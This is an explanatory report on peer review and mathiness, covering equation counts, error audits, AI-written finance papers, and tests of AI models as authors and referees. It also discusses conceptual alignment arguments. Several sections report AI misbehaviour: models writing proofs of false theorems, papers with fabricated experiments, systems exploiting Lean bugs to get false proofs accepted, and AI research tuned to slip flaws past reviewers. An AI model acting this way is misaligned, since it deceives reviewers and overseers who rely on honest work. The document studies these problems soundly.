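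Economists also respond to presentation, but in one experiment they favored papers that were easier to read. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors make 30 papers by economics PhD students easier to read without changing the technical content. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five edited ones, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. On average, they put the chance that they would accept an original paper for a conference at 59%, and editing raised it by 8.4 percentage points. Editing raised the rating of overall quality by only 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, so a small change in a rating can accompany a noticeable change in the chance of acceptance.

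J. Scott Armstrong had found the opposite in 1980, when he rewrote the conclusions of four management papers and experts preferred the versions that were harder to read. Feld and colleagues tested more papers, had professional editors revise them, and showed readers whole papers instead of conclusions, so their result deserves more weight. If equations make a paper harder to follow, they could hurt an author more than they help. However, the economists in Feld's study spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, which is closer to how people screen conference submissions than to how a journal referee works.

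A referee can also overlook a spurious theorem, or even like it, and still reject the paper for something else. Boudreau describes a 1998 experiment in which William Baxt and colleagues sent a fake drug trial with ten major errors to reviewers for a medical journal. The 203 people who returned reviews failed to mention 68% of the errors, but only 15 recommended acceptance. If three such reviewers voted independently, a majority would recommend acceptance less than 2% of the time.

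Referees may notice errors more often when they dislike a paper's conclusion. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent behavioural scientists versions of a manuscript that reported different results and contained an internal contradiction. About 31% of referees noticed the contradiction when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, compared with 71% when the results went against it. Boudreau warns that the 67 completed reviews were spread over five versions, so chance differences between the groups could explain much of the gap.

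A direct test of Lipton's anecdote would give some reviewers an original paper, others a copy with a true but irrelevant theorem added, and others a copy with the same amount of extra prose. The theorem would have to concern the paper's own subject, as the one about Adam did. Anyone who tried to match the symbols in Eriksson's equation to the abstract could discover that they didn't belong there. To see that an on-topic theorem doesn't support the paper's main claim, a reviewer has to understand both, so the scientists who resisted Eriksson's equation might still be misled by the theorem.

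Altering papers in a live conference could harm their authors, which may be one reason nobody has done it. Using AI models as referees would avoid this problem, as would asking human volunteers to judge altered papers outside the real review process. Feld and colleagues got their papers by offering students free editing in exchange for permission to use their work, and Goldberg and colleagues recruited hundreds of NeurIPS reviewers to take part in research.

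## Counts of equations, errors and polished prose across papers

Researchers have counted the equations in thousands of papers and checked how those papers fared. Others have counted mistakes, complicated sentences and references to nonexistent works. Nobody appears to have tested how a decorative theorem affects a paper under real review.

### Equations and citations

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the displayed equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations each paper had received by 2011. After allowing for a paper's journal and length, each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. Equations in an appendix made no difference. Theoretical papers cited equation-heavy work about as often as other work,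 so the shortfall came almost entirely from non-theoretical papers.

The 28% figure is probably too high for a typical paper. In the statistical model, the effect of equations weakens as papers get longer. The model appears to measure length from zero, so 28% would apply to a paper with no pages. The published coefficients imply a loss of about 16% for an eight-page paper, but the length term is uncertain, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

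Several readers wrote to the journal to object. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, let the effect of equations on citations differ between journals. This model fitted the data better, and in it, more equations went with more citations in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes a lot of theory. He added that biologists might avoid papers with many equations because the equations are hard to read or because biologists care less about theory, and that citation counts can't separate the two explanations. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, argued that removing the equations might make the papers unintelligible, and that citations don't measure understanding. The paper behind BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations, yet biologists routinely misread its scores.

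Chitnis and Smith (2012) thought readers should make an effort to understand the theory. Fawcett and Higginson titled their reply *Communicating theory effectively requires more explanation, not fewer equations*.

Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, plotted citations against equations for 2,000 articles in *Physical Review Letters*. They saw a slight decline in some graphs but dismissed it because it lay well within the error bars. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, replied that those bars showed the standard deviation, not the standard error. If the citation counts of 100 papers have a standard deviation of 50, their average has a standard error of only 5. In a regression on the same data, Higginson and Fawcett found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page.

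In their reply, Kollmer and colleagues stressed that the data were noisy and that correlation doesn't imply causation. Higginson and Fawcett had the better statistical argument, but the effect in physics is small, and the objection about causation applies to both fields. These studies also count all equations equally, whether or not a paper needs them.

### Equations and acceptance

*Scienceography* (2012), a study of papers on the preprint site arXiv, found theorems in at least 71% of mathematics papers and 48% of computer science papers. Computer science papers that contained theorems had 4.85 on average, compared with 5.51 for mathematics papers.

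Lipton and Steinhardt repeated the advice that equations help convince reviewers, and counts from machine learning and neighbouring fields are at least consistent with it. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) describes programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper, and the number of theorems or equations was among the features that contributed most to the predictions. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) reports that accepted papers at a major language-processing conference tended to use more mathematics of a particular kind, judging from a few phrases the researchers selected by hand. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Papers with more equations tended to get higher scores for contribution, but their novelty scores were hardly higher.

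The most recent of these studies, *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026), used simple features of papers to predict whether they were accepted. It was right 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Papers with denser mathematical notation were more likely to be accepted in one of the study's two collections. The labels in that collection are imperfect, because the researchers counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings.

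None of this shows that adding equations to a paper helps it. Suppose a conference accepts 40% of theory papers and 25% of applied papers, however many equations each contains. If theory papers average twelve equations and applied papers three, the number of equations will predict acceptance, but adding nine equations to an applied paper would not improve its chances. *PeerRead* similarly notes that such features may reflect strong papers or may bias reviewers.

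Equations may also make a method harder for others to use. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods in published papers and succeeded less often when a paper had more equations per page. The papers he rated most readable averaged 2.25 equations per page, while the others averaged between 3.6 and 3.9. He suggested that equations make papers harder to read, or that harder algorithms need more of them. But in his later analysis, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), papers with more proofs took less time to reproduce, up to about one proof for every two pages, and having no equations at all was a disadvantage.

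### Mistakes by year

With their GPT-5 checker, Bianchi and colleagues also found that the number of mistakes per paper had grown. TMLR is a machine learning journal.

| Venue | Mistakes per paper, first year | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially serious mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

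The mistakes in mathematics, just over half of the total, ranged from typing errors in equations to invalid proofs.

One of the serious mistakes was in a theorem about networks that process graphs (sets of points with links between them). According to the theorem, different graphs always get different summaries under certain conditions. A human reviewer refuted it with two graphs of two unconnected points each. The points start with the numbers 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. If the network's only layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and the summary collects the numbers from before and after the swap, both graphs get the same summary of 0, 1, 2 and 3. In another paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

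To verify the checker, Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers in which it had reported a potentially serious mistake and divided them among themselves. They confirmed 83% of the flags. The 60 papers don't represent the whole collection, and the judges had built the checker, so outsiders might have confirmed fewer. Some false alarms came from the software that reads the PDF files, which in one case dropped a square root sign and led the checker to flag a correct formula. The checker rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes serious and the judges rated 86 serious, but only 62 were rated serious by both.

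The rise might not mean that authors have become more careless. NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file only in 2024–25, so the checker has more pages to search in newer files. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper, and the number of mistakes still rose. But ten pages can contain more checkable statements than they used to. If a paper in 2021 made 100 such statements and one in 2025 made 200, the error rate per statement would have fallen from 3.8% to about 3%.

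Better detection is another possible cause. The same checker read every year's papers, so improvements in AI models can't explain the trend, but it might work better on recent papers. If it found 50% of the mistakes in 2021 papers and 78% in 2025 papers, the true number per paper would be the same in both years. It might also raise more false alarms about recent papers, and Bianchi and colleagues did not report its accuracy by year. For false alarms alone to explain the rise at NeurIPS, the share of correct flags would have to fall from, say, 90% to 58%. A change that large seems unlikely, so some of the rise in mistakes per paper is probably real.

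Differences in error detection matter much more when people compare different studies. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which researchers found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers (45%). The GPT-5 checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of the papers it checked. The two studies covered different topics and looked for different things, so the gap is not evidence that papers have gotten worse.

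Even the choice of AI model greatly changes the count. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers and gave three leading models the same instructions. The shares of errors the models found differed by about 50 percentage points. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and seven were missed by every system he tried. All seven were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. An unreported specification search is also an omission, so error counts are likely to miss it.

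### Polish as a lost signal

Polished writing used to take effort, so readers could treat it as a rough sign that the author had also taken care over the research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether that still held once AI could supply the polish. They measured how complicated the writing was with a standard readability formula, in which longer sentences and words raise the score. They trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them to identify newer abstracts that AI had probably helped to write.

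Among preprints posted since 2023 with no sign of AI help, those with more complicated writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among the AI-assisted preprints, those with more complicated writing were less likely to appear in one. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

Complicated prose is a questionable measure of good writing, since the economists in the experiment by Feld and colleagues preferred papers that were easier to read. The detector also misses heavily edited AI text, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from careless authors. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause, and their data predate far more capable models, which they say could amplify the pattern or reverse it.

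They also reported that researchers on arXiv posted about 36% more papers after they started using AI. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a serious flaw in that estimate. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each researcher's adoption of AI to the first month in which the detector flagged an abstract. If the detector flags 10% of abstracts at random, the chance of at least one flag is 10% in a month with one paper and 41% in a month with five. Adoption therefore seems to happen in busy months, and the month before, which by definition contains no flagged paper, tends to be quiet.

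Renault and colleagues reran the analysis with a meaningless detector that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". Output appeared to rise by almost exactly as much as with the real detector. Their criticism does not affect the result on complicated writing, which compares papers and does not depend on when anyone adopted AI.

Other studies disagree about how much AI has changed scientific writing. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers but at most 9% in mathematics papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) concludes that AI's overall effect on research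 remains limited.

### References to papers that don't exist

A long list of references also suggests scholarship, and it is much easier to check than a theorem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Before AI writing tools spread, a small and steady share of references had no match, mostly because of formatting slips or obscure sources. The researchers attributed any rise above that level to references invented by AI. If the number without a match rose from 10 to 14 in every 1,000, they would estimate that AI had invented 4, without knowing which ones.

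The estimated total for 2025 is 146,932 invented references, extrapolated from data up to August. By then, such references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Most affected papers contained only a few, so a handful of fraudulent authors can't explain the increase.

Moderators and journals caught few invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 79% of invented references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85% of those references remained in the published versions. The survival rate for invented references may be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases,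 which editors have no reason to remove.

An invented reference is good evidence that neither the author nor the referees looked up the source. It is weaker evidence that nobody read the equations, since a referee may skip the bibliography and still work through a proof.

### Whether Romer's collapse has happened

In Romer's market for lemons, readers who can't tell theory from mathiness stop rewarding either, and honest theorists give up. The machine learning counts don't show this happening, since mathematical papers still do slightly better with reviewers. Sound work also seems to be rewarded. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), Raff found that machine learning papers whose results he could reproduce were cited more, as were papers that shared their code.

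The lower citation counts of equation-heavy biology papers look more like what Romer predicted, but those papers date from 1998. The readers who avoided them were mostly not theorists, and may have lacked interest or training rather than trust.

However, the acceptance figures would look the same if reviewers were rewarding mathiness along with theory, as Romer expected them to do before the market for mathematical theory collapses. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found is slightly reassuring, because complicated AI-assisted prose did not win reviewers over. But they measured quality by reviewers' decisions, so they could not detect weak papers that fooled the reviewers.

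Error counts can't show whether mathiness is spreading either. Browning and colleagues found a few false statements even in a top mathematics journal, where nobody suspects false rigor. To find out, researchers would have to sample theorems from different years and ask specialists who don't know the year whether each one supports its paper's main claim. None of these studies did that, and none covers growth theory, where Romer thought the damage might already have been done.

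Romer's argument also depends on checking being too much work for most readers, and some kinds of checking now take little effort. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than 50 cents per paper. By October 2026 an AI prover had written machine-checked proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems that Browning and colleagues translated. These tools find mistakes and verify proofs, but a spurious theorem can pass both checks.

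## Tests of AI systems as authors and referees of technical papers

Finance referees often ask an author who has found a pattern in share prices to add an "economic story" that explains it. AI models can now write such stories on demand. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) had models write hundreds of papers containing such stories, partly as a warning.

### Theories written after the results

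Novy-Marx and Velikov searched 31,460 signals for ones that predicted which shares would earn higher returns. Each signal was a number calculated from a company's accounts, such as its current assets divided by its earnings. They dropped duplicates and signals with too little data, then applied a series of stricter tests.

| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Enough data | 17,074 |
| Returns differ significantly when shares are sorted into ten groups | 7,102 |
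| They also differ with five groups | 1,249 |
| The result survives two changes that limit the influence of small companies | 640 |
| It survives an adjustment for six known influences on returns | 183 |
| It holds up against similar signals that other researchers have published | 96 |

After the tests, GPT-3.5 named each surviving signal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about it, each with a different economic explanation. Claude received a report of the test results and instructions to propose mechanisms linking the signal to returns. Writing the 288 papers took minutes. Novy-Marx and Velikov credited them to a fictional author, I. M. Harking, named after "HARKing" (hypothesizing after the results are known).

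Some of the names don't describe what the signals measure. "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow" is the yearly change in a company's common stock divided by the previous year's receivables (money that customers owe it), so it involves neither inventory nor cash flow. In the published list, 37 signals are the change in common stock divided by some other quantity, so the model was probably inventing separate theories for many versions of the same pattern.

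A theory written after the result can still be true, but its existence is no evidence that the result is real if the author could have produced a theory for any result. Suppose that 50 of 100 patterns are real and 50 are flukes. If human theorists could explain 45 of the real patterns but only 15 of the flukes, a pattern that came with a theory would have a 75% chance of being real. If a model can explain all 100, the chance stays at 50%. Novy-Marx and Velikov did not test their model on known flukes, but their instructions did not give it the option of answering that the pattern had no plausible explanation.

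The version published in a journal, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. The model wrote four papers on each of 95 signals, 380 in all, in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. An online summary of *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* lists the four kinds of theory: one based on investors being slow to absorb news, one on how companies produce, one on how investors consume, and one the model chose freely. The explanations compete, but each paper presents the same statistics as support for its own.

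Novy-Marx and Velikov don't think that finding a result before the theory is a fault in itself. They point out that Newton, according to legend, saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. His theory then made predictions about planets and tides, which could have turned out wrong. They recommend judging an economic story partly by the new predictions it makes. The test should use data that the AI model has not seen, since otherwise it could fit its predictions to those results too.

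Human authors in finance may not have done much better. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite a study by Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann that compared patterns from peer-reviewed papers with patterns from plain data mining. Both kept only about half their predictive power in later data, so the theories and the refereeing seem to have added little.

Penn State's headline goes further than the 2025 paper. Novy-Marx and Velikov had not yet asked experts to tell the AI papers from human ones, and they still planned to check the citations and whether the theories matched the results. Nobody knows how many of the AI papers a journal would have accepted. But AI-written text is already common in economics. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham that nearly half of economics papers on arXiv, and about a quarter of National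 Bureau of Economic Research papers, contain at least one passage that a detector classifies as AI-written. The share was almost zero in 2022.

### Models asked to prove false theorems

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested whether AI models notice when a theorem is false, as a competent referee would. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, had a model alter each one into a plausible but false theorem, and had a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad refine the results and discard poor ones. In one case, the original problem was to find every function with a certain property. The altered version was to prove that some function other than the zero function has it, though none does.

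Petrov and colleagues tested ten models on 504 false theorems. GPT-5 did best, offering proofs for 29% of them, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user asserts. Lack of ability also plays a part. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% of the time when it couldn't.

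*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer and harder test, BrokenArXiv. The test uses 87 statements from the abstracts of research papers posted between February and April 2026, altered to make them false, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. The table compares these scores with the models' marks on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the theorems were true.

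| Model | Olympiad proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 could prove almost everything on the Olympiad but still tried to prove most of the false research claims. These models all date from May 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may do much better, since GPT-5.5 nearly doubled its predecessor's score.

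Both tests prompt the model to prove a statement, so they measure whether it will object to an instruction as well as whether it can spot the error. A referee who asks the model whether a statement is true might get a better answer. The tests also contain only false statements, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model on pairs of true and false statements, and its score on one version of BrokenArXiv rose from 40% to 87%. They then tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements. It rejected 79% of the false ones, but also 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5% before training. At these rates, if 10 of every 100 theorems in submitted papers were false, the model would correctly reject about 8 of those and wrongly reject about 46 of the other 90, so only about one rejection in seven would be right.

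AI models do better when they grade proofs of true theorems. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares three models' marks for the Olympiad solutions with human-reviewed marks. GPT-5.4 matched the human-reviewed mark of 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6's solutions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1% and Claude itself gave them 58.9%. A journal that chose the wrong model could have passed many bad proofs.

A whole paper is harder to judge than a proof. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write machine learning papers that reported experiments nobody had run. Three other models reviewed them, using a pass mark based on real conference decisions. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers, depending on how the system wrote them. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. When told to look for fabrication, they detected it at a rate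 barely better than chance.

The reviewing models were already dated in 2025, and they read each paper once and could not run code. Human referees can't usually detect invented data from a paper alone either, and the study included none for comparison. The passing scores are more worrying, because the reviewers that gave them had noticed a problem. Bianchi and colleagues' checker avoids this by listing specific mistakes and leaving the decision to people. In all these tests the researchers knew the right answer, which nobody does when a model referees a proposal for making AI safe.

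### What a proof checker leaves to the reader

Lean rejects a wrong proof however fluent it is, so errors like the one in the Adam paper should become rarer as more authors use proof checkers. To find out what remains for people to check, Coretto wrote Lean versions of five classical results in statistics. Statisticians often state such results "under the usual regularity conditions", without saying which condition each step needs. Lean requires the author to state each one. The five proofs used 32 conditions with mathematical content. The textbooks and papers that Coretto consulted stated 22 of them and left 9 implicit.

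The remaining one was a real gap in a standard proof about maximum likelihood, which estimates an unknown quantity by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. The proof uses the law of large numbers, which guarantees that an average approaches its expected value as the sample grows. The basic law covers any fixed value of the unknown quantity, but the proof applies it at a value that depends on the data and so changes as the sample grows.

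A curve can approach zero at every fixed position but not at a position that moves as the sample grows. Suppose the curve is zero everywhere except for a spike of height 1 at position 1/n, where n is the sample size. At position 0.01, the curve is zero for every sample larger than 100, and at any other fixed position it is also zero once the sample is large enough. But its value at position 1/n is always 1. Statisticians have long known how to repair the proof, and the theorem is true. Coretto chose the five cases to illustrate how such gaps arise, so the counts don't show how common the gaps are.

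Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one people care about. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Within an hour of the news reaching a Lean forum, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got excited (Nguyễn, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*). According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed that the Lean version was faithful to the conjecture as stated on the list's website. Terence Tao explained that Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

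The proof was correct, and the formal statement apparently matched the wording on the website. But that wording posed an easier problem than the one Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until a machine solved the easier one. A model can also cause such a mismatch. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned that a model may rewrite a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Coretto cites three other formalisation projects that found mismatches between formal statements and the intended claims.

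One precaution is to have someone other than the prover settle the statement. Epoch AI does this in a test built on Erdős problems, where software checks each proof against a statement fixed in advance. For the 17 problems without an existing Lean version, the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed each machine-written statement. Reviewing the statements is much less work than refereeing 17 long proofs. The precaution works best for famous problems, where people already agree on the question. In an ordinary machine learning paper, the author chooses both the theorem and the claim it is supposed to support.

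### The dispute over proofs that nobody reads

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Lean had checked 162 of them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) called the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. By that standard, a proof that a machine has verified but no person can follow conveys only one bit of information, whether it has been verified.

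They also argue that definitions need the same long scrutiny. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its centre gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers, by arguing over examples like this one. Lean would have accepted a proof for any definition under which the formula holds, including a uselessly narrow one.

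DeMillo and Lipton also object that Lean is itself software with bugs. They describe how AI systems exploited such bugs in the summer of 2026 to get false proofs accepted, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. This is a serious weakness, but developers can fix a bug once for every user, whereas people have to catch mismatched statements one theorem at a time.

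Some of their claims go too far. They predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, although the release they attack included 162 verified papers. They also say that an unreadable proof has essentially no use, but a mathematician who knows that a statement is true can build on it and stop looking for counterexamples.

Their claims about attention are better supported. The set theorist Asaf Karagila reported in a November blog post (Karagila, 2026) that most people he had talked to were in no rush to read the papers. When OpenAI published two versions of a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one verified in Lean and a shorter, unverified one, number theorists set the verified version aside and studied the shorter one, according to Coretto.

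Coretto learned more from formalising the five results than he had from deriving them by hand, which counts against some people's fear that automation will erode theorists' skills. Most of his effort went into deciding exactly what each theorem said. He thinks the theorist's job will move from writing proof steps to stating claims and reading their hypotheses. He also expects libraries of verified conditions to help applied researchers check whether a theorem covers their model.

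These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Coretto learned by working out for himself the statements of theorems he had known for years. DeMillo and Lipton object to receiving hundreds of finished proofs that nobody has worked through. A researcher who asks a model for a Lean proof and never reads the hypotheses would get none of the benefit Coretto describes.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay in favour of formal methods, argues that most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, even love. On that view, many problems of checking AI's work reduce to whether people are asking the right question. That may be true, but a formal claim usually departs from its intended meaning when someone chooses a formal definition for a word like "robust" or "understands", and a proof checker cannot check that choice.

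Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, takes a position between the two. He expects the effort needed to produce a correct proof to fall towards zero, and thinks that a paper's value will lie in its choice of problem and its explanation of the reasoning. He wants authors to break a proof into lemmas, state which assumptions each one uses, and point out which steps are weak and which ones other researchers could reuse. Referees would then spend their time judging whether a result matters. They have little time to spare, and Lehalle reports that some journals have stopped considering new papers because they receive so many automated submissions.

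A spurious theorem would be harder to pass off in a paper written this way, because the author would have to explain what the theorem is for. But a language model might be able to write that explanation. Novy-Marx and Velikov's models took only minutes to write three sets of plausible reasons for 96 signals.

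## Conceptual alignment arguments written by AI

Economists can test a theory about share prices against next year's prices, but AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has some questions that no available experiment can settle. For example, nobody can safely build a system far more capable than its developers to find out whether it would hide its aims from them. Conceptual alignment arguments are attempts to answer such questions by reasoning.

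Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating. One example is whether a formal definition faithfully represents an everyday idea, which comes up whenever an author replaces a word like "power" or "intelligence" with a symbol. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because there are accepted methods for finding the answer.

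A wrong argument about future AI systems can survive for years because it may have no visible effect, whereas a bad training method lowers a benchmark score and a bad product breaks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares alignment with physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. In alignment, the event that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

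### Intelligence as a single number

People mixed words and symbols in these arguments long before AI models wrote any. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). Lipton and Steinhardt criticised the version of this equation in the book's Box 4.

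A toy calculation, with numbers that are not Bostrom's, shows how little the equation determines. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1.

| Assumed recalcitrance | I after 0.5 years | I after 0.9 years | I after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
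| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 2 | 10 | Infinite |

Every row satisfies the equation. Whether intelligence explodes depends entirely on what the author assumes about recalcitrance, which nobody can measure without units for effort and intelligence. The shape of the growth also depends on the unit chosen. In the middle row, I doubles about every eight months, but an author who measured intelligence by the number of doublings would see it rise at a steady pace.

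Romer's complaint about "location" therefore applies here as well. But Bostrom wrote in the main text that the expression was only qualitative until somebody specified how to quantify its terms, and McGrattan and Prescott gave no such warning about theirs. His prose claim that progress will be fast if effort grows faster than difficulty makes sense without an equation. A reader who sees solved equations in Box 4 may forget his warning.

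### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and four co-authors published in 2021, is much more careful mathematics. Alignment researchers had long argued that an AI system with almost any goal would gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. Sceptics answered that machines have no human drive for power. Turner and his co-authors wanted to replace these intuitions with theorems.

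They studied optimal policies. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and an optimal policy makes the choices that collect the most reward. Suppose an agent can go left to outcome A, or right, where it can then pick B or C. If the rewards for A, B and C are random numbers between 0 and 1, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal two times in three.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards that way. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the outcomes in six orders. The 9 goes to A in two of them and to B or C in the other four. If A means being switched off and going right keeps 99 outcomes open, then by the same reasoning, it is optimal to avoid being switched off in 99% of the orders.

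Turner and his co-authors defined the power of a position as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from it across many reward functions. In the example, going left is worth 0.5 on average and going right is worth 0.67, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The example also assumes that the agent doesn't mind waiting. If B and C arrive one step later than A and the agent values a delayed reward half as much, going right is best only one time in three. The theorem about larger sets of final outcomes therefore applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run.

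"Two times in three" is a share of reward functions. To turn it into a forecast about a trained AI system, an author must assume that developers' choice of rewards resembles a random draw, although developers choose rewards deliberately and could reward A. The author must also assume that training produces something close to an optimal policy, and must connect the formal definition of power with the everyday one. Going right keeps an option open but takes nothing away from anybody, and calling this "power" makes it sound more sinister.

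*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results did not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. People later cited its theorem as if it had proved this. Turner, the paper's lead author, became a critic of this use. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that reward changes a network's weights during training and need not be what the trained network pursues. If so, theorems about policies that maximise reward are weak evidence about trained systems.

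In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the mathematics to some non-optimal ways of making decisions. The original theorem also shows, contrary to the sceptics, that an optimal agent can have reason to avoid being switched off without any human-like drive. Sugden allowed this narrow use of consistency proofs. Experiments on systems that people train can partly answer the separate question of how likely the behaviour is in those systems.

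### Why AI authorship could make it worse

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect errors in AI-written alignment research to be harder to spot than errors in human work, even if the AI does not intend to deceive. Developers train models partly on human approval, so on tasks where human judgement is unreliable, training favours work that looks right to reviewers. The mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

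Suppose a model writes 50 sound arguments and 50 flawed ones, and reviewers accept all the sound arguments and a tenth of the flawed ones. About 9% of the accepted arguments are flawed. If further training teaches the model which kinds of flaw reviewers miss, and they then accept 40 of the 50 flawed arguments, the share rises to 44%, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before. An irrelevant equation could help an argument get accepted, as it did with some of Eriksson's readers, though he tested people reading short abstracts, not alignment researchers.

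Bowkis and colleagues also expect kinds of mistakes that people don't make. In their example, an AI doing research names a test for hidden scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. Human reviewers can easily understand this mistake once someone points it out, but might not think to look for it.

### Tests of judgement

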